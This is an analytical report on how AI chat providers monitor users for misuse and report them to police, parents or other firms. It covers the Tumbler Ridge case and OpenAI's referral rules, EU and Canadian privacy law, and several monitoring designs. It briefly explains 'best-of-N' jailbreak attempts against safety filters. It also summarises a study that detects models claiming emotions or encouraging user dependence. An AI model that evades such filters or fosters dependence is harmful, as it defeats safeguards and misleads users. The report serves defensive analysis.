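The release of the conversations may settle some of these points. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a judge ordered them released on 8 December, except for passages on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had invoked British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge called this a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts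 the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

### What Canada's privacy authorities have found

No Canadian privacy authority has published findings on how OpenAI handled the account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information, opened an investigation in June 2026 when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC announced the challenge in its *Newsroom* on 27 October and had listed no findings there by late November.

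La Presse Canadienne reports in *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) that the investigation concerns ChatGPT's use of personal data in its replies, and whether that use was appropriate when the replies might influence behaviour. The investigation may therefore not determine when a company should call the police.

Federal and provincial regulators published joint findings against OpenAI in May 2026, but on a different subject. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) covers how the company first trained and launched the chatbot, and the regulators examined only the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

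### OpenAI's referrals and notices to parents

OpenAI's earlier rule allowed a referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Futurism writer Al-Sibai reported that even this rule outraged users. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company did not automatically refer people who threatened only themselves, because it wanted to respect their privacy.

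Under the current, similarly worded rule, OpenAI notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The main change is that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI notifies them. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that it did not publish the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. The total therefore doesn't show whether the looser criteria led to more reports or how many of the reports were right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those details.

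For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now seems to contact the police about urgent threats far more often than the police contact OpenAI about them.

One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had suggested or encouraged any of the plans. A report to the police should include enough of both sides of the conversation for someone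 else to judge it.

Parents are another possible recipient. Before July 2026, OpenAI notified some parents when a teenager showed signs of acute distress, without giving them access to the conversations. That month it also began notifying parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off* (2026). Only parents who have linked their account to their child's receive these notices.

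A notice to a parent is much milder than a visit from the police, and the parent may know that the alarming text was a short story for school. But a notice could endanger a teenager who is writing about violence at home. The hypothetical provider should have a person check for this risk before it sends a notice, tell teenagers in advance that such notices exist, and leave out of the notice anything the parent doesn't need to know.

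### When the law permits a report

Suppose a user tells a provider's AI assistant that he will stab a named neighbour tonight. Under the GDPR, the provider can rely on vital interests as its legal basis for passing his record to the police, because this basis covers protecting other people's lives as well as the user's own. Under Recital 46, the provider should use this basis to protect someone else only when no other basis clearly applies.

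A company can rely on legitimate interests in less urgent cases. Under Recital 50, it has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security, in individual cases or in several cases involving the same crime. In *Meta*, the CJEU did not accept fighting crime in general as a legitimate interest of a private company. The two are compatible if the recital covers a report about one user and the judgment rules out an ongoing programme of collecting data for the police. A reviewer could then report the man with the knife, but the company could not send the police a weekly list of everyone with a risk score above 0.9.

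The provider also needs authority to handle criminal offence data, and an exception that allows it to share any health data in the report. The provider should leave out the man's questions about his depression unless the police need them to deal with him safely.

Canada's federal privacy law, the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), has two relevant exceptions to the rule that a company needs consent:

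- On its own initiative, a company may tell a government institution about a breach of the law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed one, is committing one or is about to.
- In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, it may tell any person who needs the information. It must then inform the user in writing without delay.

The emergency exception could cover a call to a school as well as to the police. However, it requires the company to inform the user, which could warn a dangerous person. The first exception has no such requirement, so a company with good evidence of a planned crime would probably prefer it.

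Neither exception requires a known target, means and time. Depending on what the user had written, Canadian law may therefore have allowed OpenAI to report the account in June 2025, even though the account did not meet the company's own threshold for reporting.

### Reports to foreign police

A report that leaves the EU must also meet the GDPR's rules on international transfers. Article 49 has an exception for transfers that protect someone's life, but it applies only if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It doesn't cover a user who is planning a stabbing, because he is capable of consenting even though he would refuse. Another exception covers important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise that interest. A third covers a company's compelling legitimate interests in rare, limited cases, and the company must inform both the regulator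 and the user.

It is safer for the provider to report a user in Lyon to the French police, who can contact other forces through their own channels. Going through the FBI in the Brazilian case was convenient for an American company, but it gave the user's data to a second country's authorities.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a company can hand over data on the order of foreign police only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or if another of the GDPR's grounds for transfers applies. Companies can also refuse weak requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

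### Whether any law requires a report

In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, current or likely to happen. It is debatable whether a chat assistant counts as a hosting service. If it does, the provider would have to report a user whose messages raise such a suspicion.

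"Suspicion" and "likely" also suggest a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", so a company that applied OpenAI's rule to its European users might report too few of them. But the duty begins only when the company becomes aware of a threat, and the article does not require it to search for threats. A company presumably becomes aware when a reviewer reads the flagged material, but it might not if the flag goes unread.

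In Germany, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits an offence by not reporting it. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the organisation that X might have contacted about Danny Mekić. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. No comparable federal law requires services to report a user who talks about a shooting.

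Canada's privacy law allows companies to report users to the police but does not require it. Nagai's *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) notes that Bill C-22, which the government introduced in March, would help police obtain data from foreign companies but would not make AI companies report troubling behaviour. The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, wants any new reporting duty to include "appropriate thresholds".

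The courts could create a legal duty to report before parliament does. OpenAI's threshold for reporting was an internal rule, and 정 argues that a case falling below it does not prove that the company had no such duty. The judges will have to decide whether the rule itself was careful enough.

### What a lower threshold would do

People who plan to kill are much rarer than people who misuse an assistant in other ways. Suppose ten of the invented provider's 10 million users are planning a killing in a given year. The provider could choose among three rules for reporting them, with these invented results:

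| Rule | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, means and time are all clear | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| A reviewer sees a credible risk | 6 | 200 | 2.9% |
| Every ban for violent content | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

The second rule finds three more planners than the first and reports 190 more harmless people, or about 63 for each additional planner. The third finds another two planners and reports 900 more harmless people for each. Many people would accept 63 police visits to prevent a killing, but a report doesn't guarantee that the police can prevent anything. Some visits would also go badly, for instance if armed officers woke a frightened family at night.

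A lower threshold can protect fewer people. If the police have time to investigate only 100 reports properly, they can examine all 13 under the first rule and reach three planners. Under the second rule they receive 206 reports, and a random 100 of those would also include about three planners. Under the third rule, a random 100 would probably include none.

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know which users own guns or have threatened someone before, and can investigate them first. Suppose five of the six planners under the second rule have such a record, but only 20 of the 200 harmless users do. The police could then reach five planners by investigating 25 people. The other 180 harmless users would avoid a visit, but their names would still be in a police file.

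The provider can't do this check itself and shouldn't try to, because it would need access to police records on its users. But it can state the measured precision in each report, so an officer who receives one under the second rule knows that about 33 in 34 users reported this way are harmless.

OpenAI's own referral rate seems low. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million users. At that rate, the invented provider would make about 16 referrals a year. This is close to the volume under the first rule, although OpenAI's criteria sound more like the second.

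### Blame for reporting and for staying silent

A company that searches conversations for danger may take on more legal responsibility than one that doesn't, because a court may see it as controlling the risk. 정 calls this a paradox and describes a similar problem under Korean law. A company may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a danger. If it does report, it may face a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to justify disclosing the user's data.

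This gives companies a reason to monitor users' conversations less, but doing so would protect them only partly. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases also claim that GPT-4o was a defective product, and this claim doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI saw the conversations. A developer with duties under the AI Act can't simply ignore serious risks either.

A company that does review its users' records has more reason to report too much than too little. Bereaved families sue and the press investigates when it misses a threat, whereas a person it wrongly reports is left to explain an embarrassing police visit and may never learn which company caused it. A manager who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to send doubtful cases to the police and let them decide.

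정 recommends that companies decide in advance who may order a report and how to assess a threat's target, timing and specificity. They should record the reasons for each decision in a form nobody can change later. The invented provider could then defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, whether or not it had reported the user. It should also ask the police what became of each report and raise its threshold if almost none concerned a real danger. Whenever it loosens its reporting criteria, it should recheck recent bans for violence.

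### Sharing flags between AI companies

A banned user can move to a competitor, so AI companies have a reason to warn each other. They already do so in individual cases. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) also cites Lantern, a programme through which technology firms exchange signals about child abuse.

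Fraud databases are the closest precedent for a permanent shared list. In the UK, members of the fraud prevention body Cifas may add a case only if their evidence would support a report to the police. Other members must not reject a customer just because of a match. Dutch banks and insurers run a similar warning system, which requires a licence from the data protection authority because it contains criminal offence data. Canada's privacy law lets companies exchange data without consent to investigate a breach of contract or law, or to prevent likely fraud, but only if asking for consent or telling the person would compromise the investigation or fraud prevention.

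These examples support sharing evidence of specific fraud, such as a forged payslip, which is false whichever bank receives it. A shared list of suspected AI misusers would be harder to justify, because a request for a program that records keystrokes, for example, may be misuse or honest work depending on who makes it. AI companies' rules also differ, so one may ban a user for something that another allows.

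Errors would also do more damage if companies shared a ban list. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 10,000 different people, and everyone uses all five services. With separate lists, each of those 50,000 people loses one service, but if all five companies enforce a shared list, each person loses all five. Ines then couldn't switch to a competitor while she appeals. The competitors would probably know only that she was on the list, not why. As in the SCHUFA case, the company that supplied the flag might then be responsible for a decision that another company carried out.

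The benefit of a shared list is also smaller than it appears. OpenAI failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge user's second account on its own service, where it had far more data than a shared list would contain. Such a list may miss someone who signs up elsewhere with a new email address, but it will still identify an innocent user on it who keeps the same name and payment card.

A narrower exchange would be easier to defend. The companies could share descriptions of conduct without naming any user. They could name individuals only for a few serious harms, after a reviewer has confirmed the breach, and with the evidence and an expiry date attached. The recipient would respond to a warning by checking its own records and would act only on what it found there. If the first company reversed its ban, it would normally have to tell every recipient.

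## Comparing monitoring designs against safety and the law

A provider can pass on only what it has stored, so its monitoring design largely determines what could reach the police or a competitor. There are six basic designs, and most providers combine several.

### Filters without memory

In the simplest design, a filter reads each request and the rest of the current conversation, then either blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. It stores nothing. When Claude Fable 5 was new, its filters could send questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. That rate would be far too high for suspending users, but it is tolerable if they only receive a weaker answer.

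The filter catches requests that reveal the misuse by themselves. Because it has no memory, it misses projects split across several conversations and cannot count failed attempts. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N" attacks, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success.

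This design is the easiest to justify legally because the filter probably doesn't profile anyone. Article 9 is the hardest requirement to meet, since the filter still searches conversations about illness and faith for signs of misuse. The provider can reduce the problem by discarding the text immediately and using the result only for that one answer. It should also let users attach a refused request to a complaint, because its staff would otherwise have no record of what the filter refused.

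### Thirty days of conversations

A provider can instead store conversations for a short time, search them automatically for patterns and then delete them, as Anthropic does under its 30-day rule. This catches split projects, stolen keys and groups of linked accounts if the evidence falls within the storage period. Ines's three requests came within 18 days, so a 30-day window would include them all, but a 14-day window would never contain all three at once. Neither window would catch a fraudster who waits five weeks between steps.

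Necessity is the hardest test to meet, because the provider stores everyone's conversations to find a few more cases of misuse. The provider can better justify this by searching only accounts that have already shown a warning sign, excluding sensitive topics, and measuring how many cases the search finds that the filter misses.

The company that stores the data need not be the one that built the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how Amazon's cloud business keeps certain customers' traffic without sharing it with the models' developers. Some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, so AWS also offers a mode in which its own staff review conversations. Users' conversations are kept from the developers, but users still have to trust AWS with them.

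### Confirmed breaches and predictions

A violation record whose entries expire works well against people who keep offending from the same account, but it does nothing about a first offence or a banned user who opens a new account. A strike system also lets everyone break the rules a few times before being banned, so the provider should be able to ban someone immediately for the most serious breaches.

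Careful review can make this design harder to justify under Article 10, because a confirmed finding that Ines was preparing a fraud is closer to a criminal accusation than an unreviewed flag is. The provider could record what she did and which rule it broke without concluding that she had criminal intentions, but this may not be enough where the conduct is obviously criminal.

A continuous predictive score can trigger a response before anyone has confirmed a breach. It may also detect misuse that develops over months, because the provider can keep the score after deleting the conversations. Like the violation record, it fails when people change accounts. Its main advantage over a 30-day search with human review is speed, which matters greatly when a thief is sending thousands of requests with a stolen key. In Ines's case, an automatic suspension would come a few hours sooner at most.

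If the score triggers suspensions by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR is the hardest EU requirement to meet. The provider could fix this by using the score only to decide which accounts a reviewer examines first. It would still have to justify keeping a score for each user, when in most cases it could instead calculate a new one from the last 30 days of activity.

### Strict limits and verified users

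The provider can also apply strict limits to everyone and relax them for users who prove who they are and what they do. Ines can then show in advance that she is a security trainer, so the provider no longer has to guess this from her requests.

OpenAI launched such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in early 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI added further tiers in April and gave users in the highest one GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic had allowed only about 40 organisations to use its comparable model, Mythos Preview. In May OpenAI began a limited preview of a successor model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

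The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red. OpenAI checks an individual applicant's identity, subscription type, account security and hardware security keys (small devices that confirm a login). It also considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An independent trainer like Ines may find this ability harder to demonstrate than a bank's security department would.

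Some safeguards still apply to approved users. In OpenAI's coding app, the user switches on reduced refusals for a particular request. Even then, OpenAI blocks stealing login details, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. Ines's training email could therefore still be refused, because a fake phishing email looks like an attempt to steal login details.

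This design limits dangerous help even for misusers the provider never notices. It also works better against banned users who return, because new accounts start with the strict limits. But it does not stop misuse built from ordinary requests, such as drafting price enquiries for restricted goods, and it makes verified accounts more valuable to thieves. That is presumably why OpenAI required phishing-resistant logins from June 2026.

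Data minimisation is the hardest legal test, because users have to provide identity documents to do work that may be legitimate. Still, if 50,000 of the invented provider's users applied, the other 99.5% would not have to provide any. An outside company could check the documents, report only whether the user passed, and delete the images. The provider should also accept other evidence, such as confirmation from an employer, and have a person decide on failed applications.

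Verified access can conflict with customers' wish for secrecy. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI has warned that it may limit access to its more permissive models where it can see little of what users do, particularly under zero retention. A security company whose clients need strict confidentiality may therefore have to choose between the strongest privacy terms and the most useful model.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

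The sixth design keeps conversations away from the provider's staff, or prevents the provider from connecting them to a person. Anthropic's version for businesses is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic's 30-day rule had deterred organisations including the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose its private test questions.

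Under EFS, a business customer can use its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and logs, to store the data needed for Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. Anthropic sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

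Customers can decide independently whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the keys and whether to have only automated review. These choices do not change the model's behaviour, its price or the number of requests a customer may send. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. A bank that helped with the design wrote, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

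Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers. Not every business can do so yet. Applicants must complete a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that this does not guarantee access. On Amazon's platform, eligible customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will store their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS still describes customer-owned storage and keys as plans.

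The temporary zero-retention terms cover only a business's own internal applications. Anthropic still runs its filters on live traffic and can withdraw the terms, for example after misuse. These conditions are sensible because EFS works best when the customer is honest. If a thief has stolen a bank's key, or an employee is using the bank's account to write malware, the bank wants to know and is in a good position to investigate. But if the business itself is committing the fraud, as with the studio behind the dating apps, the flags go to the perpetrators, so much of the safety depends on the eligibility check.

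EFS also changes who learns about an individual user. If a researcher at a pharmaceutical company asks an unusual question about a virus, the flag goes to her employer, whereas under the 30-day rule a stranger at Anthropic might have read the question. Her employer can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, but it can also fire her. The employer needs its own legal basis for monitoring staff and should tell them about the monitoring.

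Keeping the data on the customer's servers does not exempt Anthropic from the GDPR. The CJEU held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018) that a company can be a joint controller without access to the data. Anthropic decides what the monitoring looks for, so it may well share responsibility with the customer. The two should agree in advance who answers an employee's request to see a flag.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also objects to both companies' plans because software has to unlock the conversations to search them. A promise that employees cannot see the data therefore does not rule out access by the company's systems. When the comparison appeared in the summer, neither company had published an independent audit or its exact criteria for flagging. It was also unclear whether a court hearing a case against the AI company could demand logs from a customer's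 servers.

### Alerts without the conversation

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed for its zero-retention customers, gives the provider slightly more information than EFS appears to. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report under US law and keeps for manual review.

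An alert with ten categories and three levels of severity can take only 30 values, far too few to reveal what someone wrote. But it gives OpenAI's staff very little to judge. A reviewer who sees only "cyber, severe" cannot tell a trainer from a fraudster, so suspending a person on that basis would hardly involve meaningful human review. The customer can release the relevant conversation to support an appeal. The provider could also require the customer to review any non-urgent suspension before it takes effect.

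In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that a system that detects misuse without retaining enterprise data is feasible but hard to verify, and that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer.

Confidential computing could make these promises easier to check. A special processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also signs a digital fingerprint of the running program, a step called remote attestation. The customer's system releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches an approved program. That program might read the conversations but output only a short alert.

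Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, names appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Updates are difficult because every change to a filter changes its fingerprint. If customers have to approve each version, the provider may respond too slowly to a new attack, but if they approve updates automatically, a future version could output whole conversations without anyone noticing. An independent auditor could inspect new versions quickly and publish their fingerprints.

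Neither company's system helps the hypothetical provider much, because most of its users are individuals with no cloud storage account and no security team to receive flags. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Groups, tokens and devices

A consumer service can use aggregate analysis. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, another model describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. Staff can see, for example, that many people are asking for a new kind of fake invoice, without having to read anyone's conversation.

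Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic had to identify the accounts to remove the network, so aggregate analysis protects privacy only until the provider wants to act against someone. It can also miss small operations. If the invented provider discarded groups with fewer than 50 accounts, it would not see a group like the 29 accounts behind the fake news in Bangladesh. The legal difficulty is showing that the groups are anonymous, so the provider should test whether an outsider could recognise anyone in them.

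Anonymous rate limits control how much people use a service without recording who they are. The provider checks an account once a day and issues, say, 200 digital tokens. The user's device creates a random number for each token and disguises it before the provider signs it. The device then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the provider has never seen. When the user spends the token on a request, the provider can tell it is genuine and unused, but not who received it.

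Such a limit would make bulk misuse more expensive. In the distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, each account sent about 850 requests on the busiest day. A limit of 200 would have forced the operators to run about 15,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to send the same volume.

The tokens could also limit how many refused requests a user can make. If the provider returned a fresh token after each ordinary request but kept the token after a refusal, a user who began with 20 tokens would run out after 20 refusals. The earlier attack, with a 1% chance per attempt, would succeed only 18% of the time with one batch of tokens. But Ines needed only three requests, so the limit would not have affected her. Users also lose their anonymity if they log in to see saved chats, or if the provider records network addresses alongside the tokens.

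Another variant leaves the analysis on the user's device. *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds up signs of fraud during a chat. If the total passes a threshold and the user consents, an AI takes over and keeps the scammer talking. Instead of the chats, devices send the central server encrypted updates to the detection model, with random noise added. The system suits potential victims, who want the protection. A person preparing a fraud would switch it off, so a provider cannot rely on it to police its own users.

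### Measuring the model's responses

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in November 2026 monitoring the model instead of its users. They were concerned with psychological harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which depends on circumstances the provider cannot see. They therefore looked for eight behaviours in the model's answers that could plausibly contribute to such harm.

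Four of the behaviours are claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. The others are encouraging the user's attachment, presenting the model as a replacement for other people, promising to always agree with the user, and helping the user violate someone else's privacy.

The researchers collected 47,062 answers from AI models, mostly by giving them prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. Other models labelled the answers, and a human checked a sample. In the best detector, a statistical model that needs little compute screened every answer, and a language model then judged only the suspicious ones. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the detector had a precision of 86% and found 76% of the cases. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, the screening reduced the number of judgements the language model made by 97.1%.

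The precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the behaviours are rarer than in this test. The human labels came from a single person. One of the eight behaviours, helping someone spy on another person, is close to misuse, but the study does not show that the method works for fraud or weapons.

The invented provider could still adapt the idea by counting how often its assistant supplies working malware or a convincing phishing email. Ines's request for a keystroke program would not count because the assistant refused it, though it would have raised a user score, which depends on what she asked for. If the provider grouped the results by model version, it could find out which safeguard had failed and fix it for everyone without evaluating any user.

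This method would not catch the procurement manager in Moscow, since harmless answers about magnetometers don't show who will use them. It would not stop an individual misuser either. The GDPR still applies, because answers often repeat what the user wrote. The method becomes profiling once the provider adds up the results for each account. The provider might then label an account with many answers that encourage attachment as, for example, "emotionally dependent", which would be health data. Akpinar and colleagues want to combine signals over time, so a provider that adopts their method should decide in advance whether to combine them by user or by model.

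### The six designs side by side

| Design | Catches best | Often misses | Hardest legal test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without memory | Requests that reveal the misuse | Split projects and repeated attempts | Exception for sensitive data | Discard the text at once and use the result for one answer only |
| 30-day storage and search | Split projects, stolen keys, linked accounts | Steps more than 30 days apart | Necessity | Search only after a warning sign and measure the extra cases |
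| Expiring violation record | Repeat offenders on one account | First offences and new accounts | Criminal offence data | Record the conduct without alleging a crime, and delete it on time |
| Predictive score with automatic restrictions | Fast attacks and slow patterns on one account | People who change accounts | Automated decisions | Use the score to order the queue and let a person decide |
| Strict limits with verified access | Dangerous requests from unverified users | Stolen verified accounts and ordinary-looking help | Minimisation of identity data | Keep only the result of the check and accept other evidence |
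| Data kept from the provider | Stolen keys at honest businesses, trends, bulk use | Dishonest businesses and small operations | Reviewing and explaining a decision without the evidence | Let the user or customer release the evidence, and have the system audited |

For a consumer chat assistant, the most defensible combination is probably 30-day storage and search, a violation record, and verified access for sensitive fields. The search finds patterns, the record addresses repeat violations, and verification reduces false flags on professionals. A permanent predictive score would add little except speed, and the provider can handle the few urgent cases separately.

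### An impact assessment for the invented provider

Article 35 requires an impact assessment for this combination because the provider would evaluate users systematically and take significant decisions on that basis. It would probably also process sensitive data on a large scale. The assessment must describe the system, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and cover the risks and the measures against them. The provider must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and should seek users' views where appropriate. Nurses and security trainers would be good users to ask.

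The invented assessment covers the first three months. The purpose of the monitoring is to find users who use the assistant to prepare fraud, malware or serious violence, and its legal basis is legitimate interests. A filter checks every request. The provider keeps everyone's conversations for 30 days but searches for patterns only in those from the 300,000 accounts with a weak warning sign. Reviewers decide on every suspension and ban, and confirmed breaches stay on record for two years.

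As in the earlier example, the filter finds 600 of the 1,000 misused accounts. This narrower search finds another 180, examining about 1,670 accounts for each one it finds. The provider records why it decided against searching everyone's conversations to find 20 more.

Without verified access, the system would also send 9,000 harmless accounts to reviewers. Suppose 50,000 users verify themselves as professionals, which prevents 2,000 of these wrong flags. The queue then contains 780 misused and 7,000 harmless accounts, a precision of 10%. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 1,945 hours, the work of five full-time reviewers.

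Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly confirm a breach for 1% of the harmless ones, the provider bans 702 misusers and 70 innocent people. Automatic bans would stop 78 more misusers but would also remove all 7,000 harmless users.

| Risk | Measure | What remains after three months |
|---|---|---|
| An innocent user loses the account | Human review, a specific notice and an appeal | 70 wrong bans, or 49 if 30% of those users appeal and win |
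| The search reads sensitive conversations | A filter excludes 95% of them | About 3,000 accounts affected, if one in five of the 300,000 contains such conversations |
| Someone steals stored conversations | Encryption, logged access and deletion after 30 days | Unlikely, but very harmful to the people affected |
| A user cannot prove their profession or identity | Other evidence and a decision by staff | Some professionals keep the strict limits |
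| A verified user misuses the looser limits | Secure logins, and reduced refusals only on request | About five people, at the general rate of misuse |
| The system misses serious misuse | Blocked answers and regular tests with planted cases | 298 misused accounts, of which reviewers had wrongly cleared 78 |

The provider still needs an exception under Article 9 for the 3,000 accounts whose sensitive conversations the filter fails to exclude, and for the filter itself, even if the remaining risk is small. In an EU country without a suitable law, it should check only single requests until it has advice on which exception applies, though there is some doubt about whether even those checks are lawful.

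Under Article 36, the provider must consult the data protection authority before it starts monitoring if a high risk remains despite its measures. The EU regulators' 2017 guidelines on impact assessments describe such a risk as one with serious consequences that people may be unable to overcome, such as losing a job, or one that will obviously occur. The provider expects 49 uncorrected bans, and if 40% of those users need the assistant for work, about 20 could lose income. They can still appeal late, complain or go to court. The provider could reasonably conclude that this risk is no longer high, although a regulator might worry more about the stored conversations of 10 million people.

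The answer would change if the provider could hire only one reviewer and wanted to suspend every flagged account until that person had checked it. The reviewer would check a fifth of the queue in three months, leaving about 5,600 harmless users still locked out. That is clearly a high risk, so the provider would have to change the plan or consult the authority. Consultation would not make the plan lawful, because the automatic suspensions would also need an exception under Article 22.

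The authority has eight weeks to respond if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more if the case is complex. It can pause the deadline while it waits for information. The provider should therefore expect the consultation to delay its launch by several months, and should not treat silence as approval.

The assessment should also state which results would make the provider reconsider its decision. For example, the provider could plant harmless accounts in the queue each month. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of them instead of 1%, the provider should expect 350 of its 1,052 bans, or one in three, to fall on innocent people. It should then suspend the bans, block individual answers instead, and consult the authority if it cannot reduce the error rate.
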